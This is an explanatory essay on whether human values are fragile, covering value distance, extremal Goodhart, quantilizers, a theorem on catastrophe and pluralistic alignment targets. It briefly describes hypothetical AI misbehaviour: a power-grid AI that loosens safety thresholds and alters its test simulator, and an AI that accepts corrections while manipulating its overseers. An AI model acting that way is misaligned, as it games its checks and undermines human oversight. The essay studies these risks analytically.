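The region close enough to the target may be tiny if values that are almost right lead to worthless futures. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that some small omissions would do this. He imagines a mind that doesn't object to repetition, a mind that loves the feeling of having helped a friend but doesn't care whether it has helped anyone, and an agent that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

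Yudkowsky thinks that more than one omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission would be. He would also count a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures as a success, provided that it grew out of human values. The region could therefore be very wide in some directions and very narrow in others.

Arbital argues that if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with only 950 of them may create none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it. This is plausible if the missing 50 bytes are the ones about boredom. But as a general rule about bytes, it proves little about human values, because removing 5 per cent of almost any tightly compressed file can make the whole file unreadable.

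Yudkowsky also compares values to a phone number, because getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. *Just How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* questions the comparison, because the digits of a phone number have nothing to do with the personality of whoever answers, whereas knowledge about looking after people has essentials and details. Similarly, many parts of an aircraft can cause a crash if they fail, but most of the seating and the galley can't. The post's rough guess is that bad parents would still get about 90 per cent of a parenting manual right, and that the range from 99 to 99.99 per cent separates good parents from perfect ones.

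Those percentages are impressions, and the post gives a counterexample. A doctor who has memorized 99.99 per cent of a medical textbook, but believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds, will kill people. The share of the text that is correct is a poor guide to safety because safety depends on which part is wrong.

Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, raises a broader challenge in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. In the usual examples, somebody writes down what people value and leaves out something important, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face in words and forgetting the nostrils. A system that has learned from photographs doesn't usually make this kind of mistake. Its faces may be slightly off but still look like faces, and Grace expects learned values to be slightly off in a similar way. Even a written description might turn out well if a hundred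 people worked on it for a hundred years.

Grace also points out that the examples assume an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can correct it, and the result depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. The world already contains corporations and political processes that don't share broad human values, and laws and social pressures restrain them. By the time anyone's values become permanent, the AI's values might be close enough to human ones to produce a future people would recognize as a wondrous utopia, even if it isn't the best one possible. Grace presents this as an open empirical question.

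The comparison with faces works less well when a system searches for the highest-scoring result. An image generator that produces its most typical face gives a normal one. But if a programmer adjusts an image to raise a classifier's score as far as possible, the result is often a pattern of noise that nobody would recognize as a face. Both the generator and the classifier learned from photographs, so learning from examples doesn't by itself prevent this failure. Someone replying to Grace expects a maximizing AI to exploit the errors in its model of human morality in much the same way.

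### What "close" means

John Wentworth replied to Grace that without a way to measure distance between values, nobody can say whether nearly correct values are good enough. Two descriptions that seem almost identical to a person may be far apart in the AI's representation, or vice versa. Another researcher answered that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar. Wentworth accepted that a model with rich enough data would probably learn roughly our concept of a tree, but he did not expect the same for values. He also thought nobody could check whether a model's measure of distance matched ours.

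The ten outcomes show how much the choice of measure matters. One natural measure counts the swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into another. Suppose a woman ranks the outcomes from A down to J. An AI that reverses everything below A is 36 swaps away from her, out of a possible 45, but it still brings about her favourite outcome. An AI that exchanges only A and B is one swap away, yet it brings about B instead. She will hardly mind if she likes B almost as much as A, but she loses nearly everything if A is a flourishing world and B is an empty one.

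The number of bits needed also depends on which rankings count as close enough. Ten rankings, including her own, are within one swap of hers, and narrowing all the possible rankings down to those ten takes 18.5 bits. Narrowing them down to the rankings with A at the top takes only 3.3 bits.

Utility functions allow a more useful measure. Let u be the woman's utility function and û the AI's. The AI brings about x̂, the outcome with the highest score on û, while x\* is the best outcome for her. If u and û never differ by more than ε on any outcome, then

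u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε ≥ û(x\*) − ε ≥ u(x\*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI prefers x̂. So if her utilities run from 0 to 1 and the AI's estimates of them are off by at most 0.01, she loses at most 0.02, however powerful the AI is. Her values are therefore not fragile when we measure the AI's accuracy by its largest error.

Human values can be extremely fragile when closeness is measured by average error. Suppose there are a million outcomes and an AI scores all but one exactly right. The exception is worth 0 to the person whose values the AI is meant to learn, but the AI gives it a 2, the highest score of all. Its average error is only two millionths, yet it will bring about the worthless outcome. Training tends to make errors small on average over the cases that come up, and nobody can check every possible future for a large error.

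### How hard the AI optimizes

This failure is an example of extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. In ordinary cases, a slightly wrong measure of value rises and falls with actual value. A powerful search covers far more cases, and the highest-scoring ones may be those where a high score no longer goes with high value.

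Alex Turner therefore argues that fragility isn't a property of human values alone. It is how much worse the future gets when somebody changes the values behind it, which depends on how strongly those values steer the future. Two people can agree about the size of an error and still disagree about fragility if one imagines an AI that maximizes without limit and the other imagines many systems with people correcting them. Wentworth would rather separate the questions by first working out which worlds an AI can reach, then asking whether the one the AI rates highest is nearly the best by our standards.

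A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose that, in the example with a million outcomes, the woman's true utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 per cent has 10,000 candidates, so it picks the worthless outcome about once in 10,000 tries and otherwise gets her about 0.995 on average. The maximizer, with the same values, always gets her 0. Quantilizing works here because the flaw is rare. It would not help if errors filled the whole top 1 per cent.

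*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about AIs that maximize without limit. The AI builds a substitute goal from information the designer supplies about what they want, then learns how its environment works and pursues that goal as well as anyone could. In one example, a power company has an AI manage its software and rewards it for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that tests its code. An incompetent AI would struggle to get even one change accepted.

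In the theorem, a result counts as a catastrophe if its expected value falls below a threshold T, which sets the tolerance. Let v be roughly the value that comes from maximizing a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. Let a be the probability that a capable AI could reach a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. Under the theorem's assumptions, a safe goal needs at least

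(1/a) × [T log₂(T/v) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in brackets grows with the number of bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, which is the region formula again. The factor 1/a is there because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to provide alternatives.

When T is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. Lowering T to 0.1 reduces it to about 0.5 bits. If a is one in a million, the totals are about 4 million and 530,000 bits. Nearly all of the size comes from the chance of reaching an outcome rather than from the tolerance.

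The main weakness is the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that someone who learns that one famine is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into independent classes, with all the outcomes in a class equally good. They argue that this hardly reduces the requirement, but their argument assumes that a whole class is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it.

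The factor 1/a in that version can't exceed m, the number of classes. Whatever the AI does, the result belongs to some class, so at least one class must have an average chance of 1/m or better. For the factor to reach a million, human values would need at least a million unrelated parts, which is close to what Yudkowsky set out to establish with his complexity thesis. The theorem is better evidence of what follows from that kind of complexity than of how complex human values are.

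Marklund and colleagues also find that weaker optimization can help. Under a fairly mild condition, however little information the designer supplies, there is a goal and a low enough level of optimization that together do better than acting on no information. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Developers already use milder optimization when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version during later training, or stop that training early. The result about catastrophe assumes that the designer fixes the goal in advance, so it doesn't cover an AI that keeps asking people what they want.

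### Other people as near misses

If small differences in values ruin everything under strong optimization, the differences between people's values should too. Carlsmith develops this argument in *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe that repeats the best experiences forever, or with blissful lives that have no contact with reality, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of lost value. If these friends still held those views after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standards they would be little better than the imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

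The argument also applies to people who agree about nearly everything. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They read the same blogs and support many of the same charities, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Carlsmith wonders whether even the classical utilitarians would split into factions, each with a slightly different idea of perfect pleasure.

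In the worked example of shared values, each person had a million bits in common with everyone else and 1,000 of their own, so only about 0.1 per cent of each person's values were unique to them. Arbital's damaged definition of happiness was missing 5 per cent. If distance from the target were measured in bytes, and the 5 per cent loss were fatal only because any loss is, then even a 0.1 per cent difference would make each person's ideal future worthless to everyone else.

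If only exactly the right values will do, a person's own later values would miss the target too. Carlsmith imagines someone whose values change slightly after reading a book, falling in love or having a bout of indigestion. By this standard, only the person as they were a moment ago could safely rule the universe, and it is no longer possible to put that earlier self in charge.

Carlsmith uses this conclusion to question the premises, without accepting it or attributing it to Yudkowsky. Anyone who would trust other people with the future, but not an AI whose values are slightly wrong, has to explain why the differences between people are less dangerous.

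### Sharing, overlap and weaker optimization

One possible explanation is that people could share. How much this helps depends on whether their values saturate, meaning that more resources eventually add little. Suppose 8.2 billion people divide the reachable universe equally. If one man's utility is proportional to his share, he gets about one part in 8.2 billion of what he could have had as sole ruler. But suppose his utility from a share s is

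s / (s + 10⁻¹²)

on a scale where an infinite share would be worth 1. His equal share then gives him about 99 per cent of the maximum, and he has almost no reason to fight his neighbours for more.

Carlsmith responds by asking whether developers could make an AI's values saturate too. If they could, the region of acceptable values might include some very strange ones. An AI that wanted paperclips, but reliably left people 10 per cent of the universe to divide equally, would still give the man in the example about 92 per cent of the maximum. The difficulty is making it do so reliably. Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to bargain with one another and leave people out, because people would have nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. Having many AIs instead of one doesn't solve this, since a universe divided between paperclips and staples is hardly better for us than one full of paperclips.

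A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that a general fear of powerful beings with different values would also make ordinary population growth alarming. Each new person slightly reduces everybody else's share of power, yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. This is a good objection to the idea that different values are harmful in themselves. It applies less to an AI that could take over, because new people grow up among us and depend on everyone else for nearly everything.

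Another explanation is that people's values overlap more with each other than an AI's values would overlap with ours. We have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, and reflection might bring our values closer together. But Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown this overlap to be large enough to withstand extreme optimization. He quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share track through the middle of a city and then end up in opposite suburbs. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of individual rights all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they agree much less about how to use a galaxy.

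Overlap could still be the right answer if nearly all people share the values that would be fatal to lose, such as caring about conscious experience, and differ mainly in things that matter less. Carlsmith's friends are a reminder that not everyone shares those values. An AI trained on human writing might also share them, or might only be able to describe them. We couldn't find out which by counting how many of its values match ours, for the same reason that the doctor's 99.99 per cent doesn't make the strychnine safe.

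The most convincing explanation is that people rarely get to optimize very hard. Laws, rivals, elections and short lives limit what anybody can do, so we seldom find out what a neighbour would do with unlimited power. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people with that much power would still create a far better world than one full of paperclips, but people's safety from one another has never depended on that. He suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power, which AI could upset. An AI's values can be further from the target while people can still correct it or switch it off, but have to be much closer once they can't.

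## Whether the argument for danger needs a single number

An AI's values can be near a target or far from it only if there is a target. The argument from bits to danger takes one for granted, although people disagree, change their minds and leave many questions unsettled. Reduced to its numbers, it has three premises:

1. There is a target.
2. To get an AI to hit it, developers must supply at least B relevant bits.
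3. Training supplies S relevant bits, and S is less than B.

The conclusion is that the AI will probably miss. Without any steering its chance of a hit is at most 2⁻ᴮ, and each relevant bit can at best double that chance, so

chance of a hit ≤ 2 to the power −(B − S)

The chance is at most a half if training falls one bit short, and at most 1 in 1,024 if it falls ten bits short. The ten-bit limit is the same whether B is 8,000 and S is 7,990 or B is 20 and S is 10. A large B makes a shortfall more likely, but the danger depends on the size of the shortfall.

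Suppose that "human values" has two admissible readings. A hit takes 100 bits on the first, where training supplies 50, and 1,000 bits on the second, where training supplies 900. There is no single B, and no one number lies above both supplies and below both requirements. The AI still almost certainly misses on either reading. So the existence of many readings refutes the first premise only if we insist on exactly one target. We can instead restate the argument as a claim about every admissible reading, which fails if training supplies enough bits on even one of them.

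The restated argument can fail because an AI that is unlikely to hit the target on any given reading may still be likely to hit it on at least one. Suppose there are ten readings, each of which ranks a different one of the outcomes A to J highest, and an AI picks an outcome at random. It misses the top outcome on any given reading 90 per cent of the time, but it always picks the top outcome on one of them. With N readings, the chance of hitting at least one target is at most N times the chance of hitting the easiest one. For the 256 reflection procedures, a shortfall of 8 bits on each therefore doesn't rule out that the AI is certain to hit a target, while a shortfall of 50 bits on each leaves at most one chance in about 4 trillion.

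### The case against a fixed target

Großmann rejects the first premise outright, arguing that specifying human values involves three separate problems. One is the normative problem of deciding what the target should be, which arises even in narrow tasks. For example, researchers who removed gender bias from a language system deleted its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which was a harmful stereotype.

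The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company optimize a protein interaction. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. Whether people would have wanted the AI to help depends on a fact that may not have existed when it helped. The dynamic problem is that values change, partly because of AI.

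Großmann also warns against choosing the target after the event. Suppose that in 2000 an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in line with its users' intentions. If transformers later did great harm, someone judging by results could say that the AI had been misaligned all along. In negligence cases, courts avoid this by judging people on what they could have known when they acted. The argument for danger likewise needs a target chosen in advance, because anyone who chooses one afterwards can nearly always find one that the AI missed.

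Only the normative and dynamic problems count against the first premise. The epistemic problem assumes that there is something to find out, and it strengthens the third premise, since data that reveal little about what people want supply few relevant bits. Großmann concludes that no one can solve alignment once and for all, not that AI is safe. This complicates MIRI's call to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, because without a unique target, people would first have to agree on what counts as a solution.

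Vinding's *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018) made an earlier case on two grounds. First, people disagree about values. Some philosophers, for example, think the ideal future population is zero, while others think it is very large. Second, no brain holds enough information to settle every moral dilemma the future will bring. Our ancestors of ten million years ago had no preferences about space colonization, and we may likewise have none about kinds of consciousness that nobody has imagined. Vinding thinks it makes no more sense to speak of "idealizing" our preferences to fill these gaps than to call the evolution of our ancestors' DNA into ours a "DNA idealization".

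The point about storage is weak because a short moral rule can rank any number of futures. Vinding has better evidence that such judgements change easily, since he moved from classical to negative utilitarianism after meeting a modest number of new arguments. But if values are as coarse as this suggests, the target would be easier to hit, as it would be if the ranking had gaps.

Some sceptics go further and treat "values" as a loose description of behaviour, which often depends more on circumstances than on what people value. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. This is good evidence that conduct is a poor guide to what people value, but it doesn't show that the students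 in a hurry didn't care what happened to the man.

### Truth on every reading

Philosophers have a well-developed way of reasoning with words that have no exact meaning, called supervaluationism. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are each neither true nor false. But "The blob is pink and red" is false, because wherever we draw the border, the blob can't be on both sides of it.

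On this account, "The target takes at least 1,000 bits" is true if the shortest reading takes 1,000 bits or more. "The target takes exactly 8,000 bits" is true only if every reading takes exactly 8,000. Oddly, "There is an exact number of bits that the target takes" is also true, because each reading has an exact number once we fix the programming language, even though the readings don't all share one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes the same oddity with heaps of grain. It is true that a heap begins at some exact number of grains, but not true of any particular number that a heap begins there. Many critics find this hard to accept, but the argument for danger doesn't depend on it, because that argument requires only a minimum number of bits.

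The blob also illustrates an easy mistake to make about AI. Someone might mean humanity's exact idealized values when claiming that the target takes a million bits, but mean the bare conditions for a tolerable future when claiming that a miss would be a catastrophe. Each claim could be true on its own reading, but the argument fails unless a single reading makes both true.

"Human values" seems ambiguous in a way that "bald" is not. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that the precise versions of a vague word lie close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the senses of an ambiguous word are usually far apart, like the two meanings of "bat". Tolerance is vague, but the choice between one woman's values today and humanity's values after reflection looks more like an ambiguity.

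Fine applies the same test to ambiguous sentences, but the philosopher Michael Tye objected to this kind of move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Tye argues that a sentence needs a definite sense before logic applies to it, so truth on every reading shows only that the sentence would be true once somebody chose a reading. This objection matters little for a practical argument, because developers who will miss the target whichever reading they choose are already in trouble before they choose one.

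According to a rival theory, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If it is correct, human values may have one exact size that we will never know, and the argument would again have to rely on a lower bound.

### When a shared lower bound survives

The figures in this table are invented. As in the earlier example, a million bits of each person's values are common to everyone. A trained model already contains that shared part, and a 20-bit pointer picks it out.

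| Reading of "human values" | Exact target, nothing free | Exact target, trained model free | Near enough, trained model free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's values today | 1,001,000 bits | 1,020 bits | 6 bits |
| Everyone's values today, combined by a fixed rule | 1,000,100 bits | 120 bits | 4 bits |
| What people would want after a specified reflection | 1,500,000 bits | 650 bits | 3 bits |
| Highest lower bound true on all three | 1,000,100 bits | 120 bits | 3 bits |

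The readings differ in every column, but each column still has a bound that they all share. That bound is enormous in the first column and almost zero when a pointer is combined with a wide tolerance.

A shared bound is only as high as the lowest figure in its column, so adding one reading can lower it sharply. Suppose we also admit the view that only happiness matters, and suppose defining happiness takes 8,000 bits. The bound in the first column then drops from about a million bits to 8,000. Anyone who wants to keep the higher figure must argue that this view is not an admissible reading of human values, which is a moral argument. The word "admissible" is also vague, and Fine recognizes that vagueness can repeat at higher levels in this way.

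Even a generous standard can take many bits to meet. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) proposes that an AI's behaviour should almost always be acceptable, if not ideal, to almost everyone it affects. Meeting this standard takes 3 bits if one AI in eight would do so without special effort, but about 20 if only one in a million would.

### Counting the same information on both sides

Suppose developers take the trained model and show it 100,000 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two answers. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so S is at most 100,000. The second column is the right one to compare with S, because the model has already been trained on a large amount of text, and no figure in that column exceeds 1,020 bits. The million bits in the first column are far more than S, but they apply to an AI that starts with nothing.

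The opposite mistake is to take the 120 bits in the second column as the requirement and also credit training with all the information in the pretraining text. This counts the same text twice, because pretraining is the reason the pointer is so short.

Even a fair comparison of totals can't prove that the AI will hit the target. Suppose the AI could acquire either the goal of giving people what they value or the goal of getting high marks from raters. If both goals lead to the same choice in all 100,000 comparisons, the comparisons contain no information about which goal the AI has acquired. The developers have supplied far more than 1,020 bits but not the one bit that would distinguish the two goals. If nothing else in training favours either goal, the AI has a one-half chance of acquiring the wrong one.

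This seems to me the most serious form of the argument, and it doesn't need a large number or an agreed one.

 Whether it succeeds depends on how training shapes an AI's goals, and measuring human values more precisely won't reveal that.

### What every reading rules out

Indeterminacy in human values is not by itself evidence of either safety or danger. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures and ten readings of human values, with no fact about which reading is correct. If 20 futures are acceptable on each reading, and none is acceptable on more than one, then 800 futures are unacceptable on every reading, and a random choice lands on one of them 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose instead that the same 50 futures are unacceptable on all ten readings, and the other 950 are acceptable on all ten but ranked differently on each. A random choice is then acceptable on every reading 95 per cent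 of the time.

A universe of paperclips presumably fails on every reading of human values, unless the admissible readings include the values of someone who thinks the ideal population is zero, as in Vinding's example of disagreement. That person might prefer lifeless paperclips to a crowded galaxy, so requiring failure on every reading is a strict test. "Paperclips would be a disaster" may still be true on every reading if each reading has to combine many people's values, or if the person objects to the killing that would come first. We could also require only that it be true on nearly every reading, but then somebody has to decide how much each reading counts.

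### Instructions, intentions and corrections

Developers could aim at something other than human values. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values as possible targets. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects nearly 40 published statements of the problem, which range from AI "doing the right thing" to AI whose goals are compatible with some combination of its stakeholders' preferences.

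Of these, obeying instructions to the letter seems to require developers to specify the least in advance, because the content arrives while the AI is working. Yampolskiy rejects it, arguing that orders conflict, language is ambiguous, and a machine can carry out an order in a way nobody wanted. In one example, a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" On a motorway, a car that followed the order literally would brake in the fast lane, when it should pull over unless the passenger had just seen a child in the road. To tell these cases apart, the car has to know what the passenger is trying to achieve.

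That makes the passenger's intention the target, and Großmann notes that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. The last is a small reflection procedure, so it raises the familiar questions of how much the passenger would have to know and how long they would have to think. The answers matter a great deal for an order like "Make the world better", but rarely for a car journey, where the car can prompt the passenger to clarify.

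Another substitute is an AI that accepts correction. In the forum discussion *Irrespective of technical questions, what values would you align an AGI with?*, one contributor argues that we don't yet have values fit for powerful optimization and may never have them. They conclude that the AI should avoid optimizing hard and cooperate with people who try to give it better values later.

Naming the people who may correct the AI takes little information, since 33 bits pick out any one person alive. But the AI must also not manipulate their judgement. Otherwise, it could accept every correction its overseers make while charming them out of every objection. To rule this out, developers must distinguish informing people from manipulating them, which requires a judgement about values. The contributor also wants the AI to cause no problems in the meantime, and people disagree about what counts as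 a problem. Still, with this target, many mistakes are survivable, provided the AI gets the part about manipulation right.

If we replace human values with another target, such as following instructions, we need a new argument that missing it would be catastrophic. An AI might fail to follow instructions only by refusing to write an email, and it could help a tyrant by following his instructions perfectly.

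### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that neither human intentions nor the popular formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless gives enough guidance to an AI that deals with many parties. They also argue that the usual justifications for both are of the wrong kind. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Gabriel's earlier paper similarly argued that the central task is to find fair ways of choosing values, and that nobody has to identify the true moral theory first.

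If people carry out such a process, they end up with a text. There would be a fact about which principles the process had produced, just as citizens who disagree about justice can still agree on which laws parliament has passed. The text would have a definite length for a given reader, though people could still dispute what its words required.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but replies that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Procedures that each have some claim to be fair can select different options. Suppose option A gives four people 10 units of well-being each and a fifth person none, while option B gives all five people 6. A majority vote would select A. People who had to choose without knowing which of the five they would be might select B to avoid the risk of getting nothing, or A because its average is higher, at 8.

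The problem is harder when the agreement is hypothetical. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues, discusses proposals to base an AI's decisions on what people with different values would agree to under the right conditions. Such an agreement has no text to consult, and choosing the right conditions is much like choosing a reflection procedure.

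*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in a proposed score for whether an AI changes its answer on principle or gives in. If only machine-learning researchers and philosophers write the marking scheme, it will tend to reward changes that follow their own standards of evidence and to count deference to other traditions, including Indigenous ones, as giving in. The paper suggests writing the scheme from several perspectives, stating which perspective it uses, or adjusting it to the setting. Someone still has to choose the standard under each of these remedies, though the choice becomes visible.

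Moving the problem from choosing outcomes to choosing a process can still be worthwhile. People who will never agree on how to use a galaxy may agree to count each vote once and publish the result. If 16 processes all seem fair, choosing one of them takes 4 bits. If all 16 would forbid turning the universe into paperclips, developers can act on that prohibition before anyone chooses a process.
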